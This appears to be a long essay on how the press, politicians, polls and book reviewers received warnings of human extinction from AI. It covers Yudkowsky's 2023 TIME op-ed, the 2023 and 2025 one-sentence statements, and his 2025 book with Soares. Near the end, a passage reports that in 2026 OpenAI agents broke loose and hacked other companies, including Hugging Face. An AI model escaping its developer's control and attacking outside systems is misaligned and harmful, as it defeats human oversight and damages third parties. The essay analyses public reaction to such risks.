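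Much of this criticism was about who backed the letter. Fortune's report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), had led with the two most famous signatories, and people continued to associate the letter with Musk. Yudkowsky had no famous co-signatories, so coverage of his op-ed had to lead with something he had written.

### From sentence to headline

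Some outlets focused on the op-ed's prediction that everyone will die. Their articles included Athrappully's *'If We Go Ahead On This, Everyone Will Die' Warns AI Authority* (2023) in The Epoch Times, The Daily Hodl's *Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented* (2023), Comic Sands' *AI Expert Warns Musk-Signed Letter Calling For 'Pause' Isn't Enough* and The FPS Review's *AI Expert Slams Letter Urging 6-Month Pause on AI Training*. Others focused on the passage about enforcement, including Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* and Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The table compares key words from these seven headlines with the op-ed sentences they are based on.

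| Words in the headline | What Yudkowsky had written | What the headline left out |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone On Earth Will Die" | This is the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions | The superhuman AI, the conditions and "most likely" |
| "We Are All Going to Die" | The same, after "If we actually do this" | The "if" |
| "If We Go Ahead On This, Everyone Will Die" | The same | Nothing, though a reader can't tell what "this" is |
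| "Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented" | Everyone will probably die unless the world stops large training runs | "Most likely", and how large the changes would be |
| "Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike" | The same, if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster | The agreement and the intelligence |
| "Bomb the Data Centers" | As above | The agreement, the intelligence and the word "rogue" |
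| "Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI" | Preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing nuclear war | Extinction |

The Vice headline is the hardest to judge. It follows from Yudkowsky's premises, since he ranked preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war and believed that building advanced AI under present conditions leads to extinction. But readers who don't share those premises, or haven't heard them, will think he prefers nuclear war to better chatbots.

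The articles usually included some of what the headlines had left out. Data Center Dynamics quoted the whole passage about enforcement. So did Vice, but it also said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept working on AI, which he had not written. Fox News made a similar mistake, reporting that he thought countries should consider using nuclear weapons. Futurism said, in its own words, that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", but it also quoted the condition about a country outside the agreement.

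### Laughter at the White House

The day after the op-ed appeared, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about both it and the letter. The White House's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), allows an unusually direct comparison of how the same audience received the two.

Doocy began with the letter. He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted regulation, and asked whether the government would regulate it. Jean-Pierre answered soberly, citing the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and a "comprehensive process" that was under way.

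Doocy then turned to the op-ed. He told Jean-Pierre that an expert believed "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development, and asked whether she would agree "that does not sound good". The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She referred again to the comprehensive process and eventually thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and returned to the subject of an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

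Doocy had not mentioned airstrikes or nuclear war, so the prediction got a laugh without them. People may not have been laughing at its certainty, though. The letter had a thousand signatories while the op-ed had one author, and Doocy's deadpan question invited laughter. The government's position was also the same both times.

Some outlets focused on the laughter. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, led with it in The Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* treated the exchange as comedy. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed Yudkowsky's sentence in full, so its readers, unlike viewers of the clip, learned that he was describing the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions.

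### Arguments among people who shared the worry

The op-ed also divided people who already took extinction from AI seriously. On the day it came out, jacquesthibs (2023) posted excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. A long argument followed there and on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded.

Some commenters thought the proposal would fail and damage the whole field's credibility, especially among people who wanted safe AI but also wanted to use it. Others feared that if AI kept improving for a few years and nothing terrible happened, people would be less likely to believe the next warning.

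A separate post argued that the threat would backfire. If China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its data centres bombed, Americans would almost certainly refuse, for fear of inviting more ultimatums, and would probably speed up their AI research and hide the data centres. The post also pointed out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have gentler options, such as sanctions, cutting off a country's supply of chips, or spending far more on safety research.

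Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what treating AI like nuclear weapons would mean. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on China or Russia.

The commenters also disagreed about how much the proposal depended on near-certainty. One who put the risk below 20% thought it was insane to risk nuclear war over it, but that doing so might make sense to someone who put the risk at 99%. Others found it strange that the difference between 10% and 90% should matter so much, since governments have long considered bombing nuclear enrichment plants to avert much smaller dangers. They could defend the drastic proposal without sharing Yudkowsky's confidence.

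Another objection was that someone whose estimate is far from other experts' should hesitate before acting on it, because the others may have good reasons to disagree. The objection applies less to an op-ed than to direct action, because Yudkowsky was asking governments to act, and they would hear from other experts too.

### What he said he meant

On 30 March, Yudkowsky responded on Twitter to people who had described the op-ed as a call for violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He said he had stated the downside of his proposal so that opponents could honestly argue that it was too great. He also saw an important difference between states using force under a treaty and a person deciding to attack someone.

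The next day he explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that governments should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if it belonged to a nuclear power that might retaliate. He thought any plain reading made this clear. His wording was less clear than he thought, because two news organisations misread it and "nuclear exchange" doesn't specify who fires first. But a careful reader could work out what he meant. The forum critic who imagined the Chinese ultimatum strongly opposed the plan and still understood it as a threat to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed countries.

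Yudkowsky's defenders often described his proposal as enforcing a treaty, but treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and this one would be enforced against countries that had not. Yudkowsky conceded this, calling an alliance that threatened non-signatories "extraordinary" and citing Israel's 1981 strike as a precedent. He also said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan. His clarification rules out a nuclear first strike and bombings by individuals, but the plan is still far more coercive than anything governments had proposed for AI.

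### Certainty or airstrikes?

Headlines give a rough idea of which part of the op-ed stood out to editors. Of fifteen headlines about it, eight featured the prediction that everyone would die, and five featured bombing or nuclear war. The eight were those of the four articles already described and of articles in Fox News, Latin Times, The Daily Wire (*'The Sky Is Not Falling' Versus 'Everyone On Earth Will Die'*) and the New York Post, whose story Glenn Beck's newsletter passed on. The five were those of articles in Vice, Data Center Dynamics, Futurism and AI Magazine (*Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed*), and of Solana's column. Of the other two, Business Insider's *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology* (2023) led with the proposed shutdown, and Reaction's *Shut down AI now or mankind will perish* combined the shutdown with the prediction.

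A lead of eight to five means little, particularly as some outlets seem to have reworked one another's stories and the sample covers only articles that are still easy to find. The prediction also combines how bad the outcome is with how sure Yudkowsky was of it, which an experiment would separate. An editor might have used the less certain "AI could kill everyone" just as readily.

All five headlines that featured bombing or nuclear war came from publications or sections that mainly cover technology, while general news outlets mostly chose the prediction. One of the five was in a trade magazine about data centres, whose readers have an obvious interest in proposals to bomb them. The two openly hostile pieces, in Vice and by Solana, were also in this group. Vice objected mainly that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other country would start a war that could kill billions, to prevent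 a danger that might never arrive.

The prediction alone made people at a press briefing laugh, but the proposal to enforce the policy with airstrikes seems to have caused most of the moral outrage. Two hostile articles and some forum threads are weak evidence for what caused the outrage, but it is hard to see how anyone could have accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence if he had left the airstrikes out.

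### A larger audience

Many of the journalists who covered the op-ed presented Yudkowsky as an authority rather than a fringe figure. Athrappully called him a foremost expert, The Daily Hodl a research pioneer, and Reaction one of the world's "AI masterminds". Journalists had a reason to build him up, because a prediction that everyone will die makes a better story when it comes from an authority. Still, their coverage introduced him as a leading scientist to readers who had never heard of him. Even Futurism, which mocked his references to children, concluded that his view "may be worth a listen".

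The coverage also took the argument to people who were unlikely to have seen it before. Yudkowsky had spent two decades writing mainly for a small online readership. Within about a week, his warning had appeared on sites about cryptocurrency, computer hardware and celebrity news, and had come up in the White House briefing room. Fox News then released an unedited interview with him, although its summary mentioned his view that stopping a country might take a "shooting war". He gave a TED talk that April, TIME named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI in September, and a major publisher later released his book on the subject.

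The airstrike clause did not shut Yudkowsky out of mainstream media, although some of his allies had feared it would. But an invitation to appear does not imply endorsement, since a producer may want a guest because he sounds outrageous.

In a podcast interview soon after the op-ed came out, Yudkowsky said he had assumed that a halt had no popular support, and wrote the piece because friends kept telling him otherwise. The polls from April 2023, in which most Americans favoured a six-month pause, suggest that his friends were right, though the pollsters did not ask about airstrikes.

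One member of the Effective Altruism Forum showed the op-ed to four friends who neither worked on AI nor belonged to the movement, and reported that they were open to its ideas. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it made sense to slow down drastically if experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the article overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps, but still wanted safeguards.

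## The one-sentence statements of 2023 and 2025

Two months after Yudkowsky's op-ed, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about the same danger. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on May 30, 2023. At 22 words, it was too short to contain an argument. The full text is: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

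Politicians responded soberly to the 2023 statement, and most Americans agreed with it in polls. But it also had famous signatories and demanded almost nothing, so its success is poor evidence that a quiet tone helps. A second statement, in October 2025, was also short but added a drastic demand.

### What the signatories left out

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* commits its signatories to very little. It contains no probability of extinction, no date and no account of how AI would kill everyone, and it proposes no law, treaty or pause. Governments need only treat the risk as "a global priority", which could be one of many.

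Someone can sign the 2023 statement while thinking extinction very unlikely. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, which is more than enough to rank the risk alongside pandemics. A researcher who gives the survey median of 5% could sign without hesitation, and so could someone who says 95%, though they would disagree about most of what should happen next.

The 2023 statement is minimal but unhedged. "The risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that there is such a risk, with no "possible", no range and no stated limitation. A hedged version might say that some experts think AI could cause extinction, that their estimates run from below 1% to above 90%, and that nobody has a reliable way to choose between them. That would be more informative, but it would also tell readers that experts disagree, the admission that Gustafson and Rice found most likely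 to weaken a message. The signatories avoided that admission by leaving out whatever they disagreed about.

The word "alongside" was still ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives three ways to read it: AI matters as much as pandemics and nuclear war, it belongs in roughly the same class, or it deserves some place in a general portfolio of risks. The organisers encouraged the strongest reading. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) used the phrase "on a par". Some journalists had dropped the conditions from the op-ed's warning. This statement had no conditions to drop, so they could only interpret "alongside", and they tended to choose a stronger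 reading.

### Hendrycks's reasons for brevity

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues were worried in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The preamble gives a similar purpose, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge is what everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Once two researchers who had worried privately see each other's names on a public list, either can raise the subject without seeming odd.

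Hendrycks was therefore trying to change what people believed about other experts, because whether a warning seems fringe depends on those beliefs. A survey can also change them to some extent, but its respondents are anonymous.

He kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers or the remedies could all sign. He told Roose that a menu of thirty possible interventions "dilutes the message", and he told Fortune that people might object to small details in anything longer (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The March letter had already drawn such an objection from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer noted that the new 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but it no longer mentions a pause.

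In ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks gave another reason for publishing the statement, saying the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement describes the stakes but not how likely extinction is, and people need both to decide how much to give up to reduce the risk.

### The names on the list

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. The list began with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed closely by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. Other signatories were experts on the dangers the statement compared with AI, including scientists who study pandemics and nuclear technology and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

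The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed even though attention to AI might come at the expense of the climate. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it avoided the fake names that had embarrassed the organisers of the March letter.

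Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the press release noted that no leaders from Meta had. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the most famous signatories of the March letter, did not sign either. According to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, LeCun had tweeted that the most common reaction of AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". In the AI Impacts survey later that year, nearly half of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which gives his claim little support.

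Nobody has published how many people declined to sign, and 350 signatures is a small number for a field with many thousands of researchers. The list is good evidence that more than a few eccentrics worried about extinction, but it can't show whether most of the field did.

### Replies from the White House and Downing Street

On the day of publication, a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war". She did not say whether he agreed, but replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the government had to mitigate its risks first. She added that Biden and Vice President Harris had recently hosted AI executives to remind them that products must be safe before release.

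The White House transcript records laughter at the March question about the op-ed but none at this one. Her answers were similar, though, since both times she referred to work the government was already doing. She also attributed the new statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk hadn't signed it, so she may have been confusing it with the March letter.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the warning more directly. He told reporters that reports of existential risk would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Five months later Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, read out the whole statement at the Royal Society and credited it to "hundreds of the world’s leading AI experts". He then added the hedges that its signatories had left out, saying that the risk was not something to lose sleep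 over "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of such risks.

In the same speech, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The statement was not the only reason for the institute, because he had met the heads of major AI companies the week before the statement came out and was already interested. But it gave him a respectable source to quote and left him free to choose a research body over new laws.

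Journalists used the names in a similar way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) describes Hinton's fear that AI could obliterate humanity, then adds, "OK, maybe that's nuts". It goes on to mention Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had given the same warning, and Altman. It notes that they had all signed the "chilling" statement, so a reader inclined to dismiss Hinton would have to dismiss the others too.

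### Vagueness, distraction and publicity

Critics complained about how little the statement contained. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it didn't explain what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The center's website described possible disasters, including AI-designed chemical weapons and systems that evolve beyond human control, but newspaper readers who saw only the quoted sentence got an alarming conclusion with no reasons for it.

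Others thought the statement directed attention to the wrong dangers. In Meyer's article the linguist Emily Bender said people should worry about the real harms that companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC she was more concerned about biased automated decisions and misinformation. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and said the real risks were global warming and nuclear weapons.

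Hendrycks replied that present and future risks "shouldn’t be viewed antagonistically", because work on today's problems can help with later ones. That is a fair point about research, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' worry about attention, because politicians and newspapers have a limited amount of it.

The most damaging suspicion concerned motives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the center's funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in the rules lawmakers wrote. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that doomsaying helped Altman market his products. Meyer thought the lack of detail had attracted the company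 heads, since it "bigs up" their technology without limiting what they could do next. PC Gamer made the same point jokingly in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*.

The charge is partly reasonable. Signing a text with no demands commits an executive to little, so his signature is weak evidence that he means it. Altman had also recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over proposed EU rules, though he partly retracted this. But he had publicly supported licences for makers of the most advanced models, and OpenAI had proposed an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy.

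A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, offers a different defence. Most leaders of the big technology companies play down or dismiss the risk of extinction, which would be strange if talking about it were good for business. But a warning could still help OpenAI or Anthropic when it wouldn't help Meta, because a company that sells itself as the careful builder of a dangerous technology has different incentives from one that sells advertising. The defence is stronger for the other signatories, since Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely and a climate scientist gains nothing from making chatbots sound powerful.

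In the terms researchers use for trust, this was an attack on the signatories' integrity and goodwill, and hardly at all on their competence. Even PC Gamer's writer called the list a "veritable bottomless buffet of big brains". Famous names made it hard to claim that only cranks believed the warning, but some of those names also let critics call it an advertisement.

### Polls that used the same wording

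A few days after the statement came out, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In July, YouGov polled 1,001 voters on the same wording on behalf of a group that campaigns for caution about AI, and 70% agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

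The gap between 59% and 70% is too large to be sampling error alone. The second poll covered voters, not all adults. How the polls handled people with no opinion may also contribute to the gap. Among those who took a side in the first poll, 69% agreed.

Agreement was lower among Harvard students, at about 40% of 273 undergraduates in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). The other 60% didn't necessarily disagree, because students could also answer "neutral". Those who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree. Asked to name their biggest concerns in their own words, students mentioned misinformation and inequality more often than extinction. Age may explain part of the low figure, since Rethink Priorities found more disagreement among people aged 18 to 24 than in any other age group, though a majority of them still supported the statement. *Views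 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* warns against comparing the Harvard and national figures directly, because the surveys differed in timing, context and whom they asked.

People can agree with the sentence without worrying much about AI or thinking extinction likely. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 68% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said zero. In an earlier poll that offered verbal options instead of percentages, about two-thirds called extinction "not at all likely". Many people must have agreed that the risk should be a global priority while thinking it remote, which is consistent for the same reason that a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could sign.

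AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its review of American polls. Most people agreed with the statement, which compared AI to other threats, but when pollsters listed those threats beside AI, people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Fewer than 1% called AI the most important political issue.

### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count towards more than one reason.

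| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | From one respondent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
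| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

The most common objection was to comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison conveys how serious the danger is supposed to be, but it can also lead people to rank the three. Some who objected to the ranking still thought AI was dangerous. Younger respondents were more likely to mention other priorities (43.3%, against 27.8% of older ones), often climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but adds that people could reject the comparison without becoming less worried about AI.

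The lack of a date may also have mattered. Many respondents thought it obvious that a danger AI doesn't pose today needs no attention today, and nothing in the statement counters that view. One, who had evidently lost patience with the warning, recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that "here we are 39 years later".

Only the roughly ten people in the table's last row came close to calling the speakers fringe. That is encouraging for the signatories, but it is weak evidence because the question was about the statement and gave people no reason to discuss who was behind it. People can also rationalise when they explain their opinions, and Rethink Priorities did not weight this smaller sample to represent the country.

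### The statement beside the op-ed

The op-ed and the statement differed in almost every way that could matter, which limits what supporters of a restrained style can conclude from how each was received. The op-ed drew laughter at the White House, while the statement drew a speech from a prime minister.

| | TIME op-ed | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Center for AI Safety |
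| Signatories | None besides the author | More than 350 at first, including the heads of three leading AI companies |
| Stated probability | No number, but extinction is "the most likely result" | None |
| Proposal | A worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by airstrike if necessary | Make the risk a global priority |
| Length | A full opinion article | 22 words |
| Outlet | TIME | The center's website, with a press release |
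| Date | March 29, 2023 | May 30, 2023 |

Hedging can't explain why the statement seemed more respectable than Yudkowsky's op-ed. The statement has no hedges, whereas Yudkowsky attached conditions to his prediction and admitted ignorance about several things.

Confidence is a more plausible cause, since "the most likely result" is a much stronger claim than "the risk". Rethink Priorities cites a list that puts Yudkowsky's own estimate above 90%. But the demand also changed, as did the number and fame of the people speaking.

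The two months between them also matter, because by the end of May a reporter who raised extinction was asking about a concern that the administration had just discussed with the industry. That month, Hinton left Google and began giving interviews about the danger, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Biden and Harris, and Altman asked a Senate committee for regulation. Public worry changed much less. In April, 71% of American adults were at most a little worried about AI, and in June 68% were.

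The March letter, which had many signatories but did not mention extinction, also got a serious answer from Jean-Pierre. Only the op-ed got a laugh, and it was the only one of the three texts with a single author. This fits the idea that the number and reputation of signatories matter more than wording, but three cases are too few to establish it. To separate the causes, researchers would have to show people the same sentence with and without the names, and with and without a demand.

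### A prohibition in thirty words

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, has much the same form as the 2023 statement but makes a far larger demand. In thirty words, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done "safely and controllably". Its preamble also shares the earlier one's aim of creating common knowledge of a "growing number of experts and public figures".

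However, the 2023 statement named the danger without proposing a remedy, while the 2025 statement consists entirely of a remedy. Extinction appears only in the 2025 preamble, hedged as "potential human extinction", at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence and includes lost freedoms and threats to national security. Someone who cares about jobs or civil liberties but dismisses the risk of extinction could sign it in good conscience.

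That probably helped make the list so varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton, Bengio and Russell along with Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

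Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed in 2023 but are not among the names in Hardin's announcement. A prohibition would apply to their companies, so the organisers' drastic demand lost them the signatories who had made the first statement most newsworthy. The demand also removed the main reason for suspicion, since nobody could easily call the 2025 statement an advertisement for the AI industry.

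More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 by that evening, and by mid-2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The later numbers measure popular support more than expert opinion, because members of the public could sign.

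News organisations covered the 2025 statement widely, and much of the coverage was about its unusual mix of signatories. The headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before the scientist. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon, and noted that Silicon Valley had ignored the same institute's call for a pause in 2023. Harrison Dupré, in *Steves Unite*, described a "staggeringly idiosyncratic array" of signatories. Journalists had asked whether the signatories of the 2023 statement were honest, but a reader of the 2025 coverage was more likely to wonder what some of the signatories knew about AI.

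The headlines in Bloomberg and Semafor also shortened a conditional prohibition to a "ban". In the institute's announcement, Russell said the thirty-word proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same announcement that "experts want to ban it".

As with the poll question about waiting until superhuman AI is proven safe, the condition might never be met, which would make the prohibition permanent. The statement also leaves open who would decide that a consensus existed, how anyone would measure public buy-in, and what to do about a country that refused to take part. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes in that last case, but signatories as different as Mullen, Prince Harry and a papal adviser would probably not have agreed on how to enforce the prohibition.

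The press does not seem to have treated the scientists as fringe figures for calling for a prohibition. Bloomberg still introduced Hinton as a pioneer of AI, and AFP as its "Godfather", the title reporters had given him when he signed the milder statement. But he had won a Nobel Prize between the two statements, and a less eminent researcher who made the same demand alone might have been introduced differently.

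## Audience responses to extinction warnings: book reviews, surveys and message tests

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of the argument in Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed. Like the op-ed, it combines near-certainty of extinction with a demand for a worldwide halt. Reviewers had room to explain what they disliked, so reviews are better evidence than headlines of what puts people off. Surveys and message tests cover more of the general public, but they mostly measured what people thought of the danger, not of the person warning about it.

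### A conditional prediction and a worldwide halt

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares attach to their prediction. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the full version, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding. The op-ed had similar conditions but called extinction only "the most likely result", whereas in the book everyone "will die" if the conditions are met. Penguin, the publisher, tells readers in its summary that "the facts are simple".

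Yudkowsky and Soares are much less sure about timing. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, with more money on each rung until the top one, which kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, and Transformer's *Book Review* quotes them as "not sure at all" that it is the next rung. Yudkowsky has sounded surer in conversation. According to Kraus, he once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

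The remedy is about as drastic as the one in the op-ed, and more detailed. Collier's *More Was Possible* notes that nobody could own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Publishing research on more efficient AI methods would be illegal. Countries would destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", a passage quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The word "conventional" rules out the nuclear strikes that some journalists had read into the op-ed. Soares told The Spectator that, as a last resort, governments should be prepared to bomb data centres even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons.

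### Six reviewers' objections

Six reviewers wrote enough to show what bothered them most. Four of them have already come up. The other two are James Ball, who wrote *The end is nigh* for The Spectator (Ball, 2025), and the reviewer for the magazine The Argument, who wrote *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Most of the six had several complaints, so it is sometimes hard to say which was the main one.

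| Review | Main objection | Also objected to | What the reviewer granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | The certainty | Gaps in the argument | Even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high |
| Reason | The argument | The remedy, the certainty | AI brings real risks, such as misuse and economic disruption |
| Collier | The argument | The certainty, the remedy, the prose | Superintelligent AI deserves serious worry |
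| The Argument | The argument | The prose, and whether a ban is achievable | Nobody should be building superintelligence |
| Transformer | The prose | Gaps in the argument, the way the authors present the remedy | AI developers must stop at some point until they know how to make advanced AI safe |
| Ball | The remedy | The argument, the prose | Some doomsday scenario will eventually be right, and it may be this one |

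All six reviewers found fault with the book's argument, but only Kraus complained mainly about certainty. The two complaints overlap, because a claim of near-certainty needs a much stronger argument than a claim of serious risk. The reviewer for The Argument agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and was exasperated that the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". The same chapters might have satisfied that reviewer as a case for a substantial chance of extinction.

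Kraus's review shows how the book's certainty creates the problem. He thinks the danger depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence goals that are safe for people, whether one with bad goals would defeat humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds it. Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky and Soares an 80% chance of being right about each question and treats the three as independent. The chance that they are right about all three is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To reach 95%, the reader would have to be more than 98% sure they are right about each one. A reader can therefore agree with most of the book, and think that building superintelligence has about a 50% chance of killing everyone, but still reject the book's level of confidence.

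Collier, who says she is seriously worried about superintelligent AI, objected most to the book giving only two sentences, in its introduction, to the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky has long expected such a jump. Collier thinks the book's near-certainty depends on it, because if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

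Collier also complained that Yudkowsky's conclusions never change. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand, and concluded that the systems would have alien goals. Companies now grow AI systems by training them on vast amounts of text, and he cites this as a reason to expect alien goals. Reaching the same conclusion after the evidence has reversed makes it look as if the conclusion never depended on that evidence. Collier acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that superintelligence of any design is dangerous, but she then wonders why they spend so long on how companies build AI today.

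Later events have weakened some objections. The reviewer for Reason argued that language models only predict text and "have no ability to act in the world". In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got loose on the internet and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kraus found it implausible that people in the book's fictional scenario would go so long without suspecting a rogue AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, points out that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company said little about it until the end of July. People did notice, which supports Kraus, but the public found out late.

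### Rejecting the remedy without rejecting the danger

Ball thought that enforcing the proposed treaty would "stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", which could itself kill everyone. He doubted that the great powers would trust one another to comply, or that China would let the United States attack North Korea over AI research. The reviewer for Reason called the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and predicted a permanent wartime footing.

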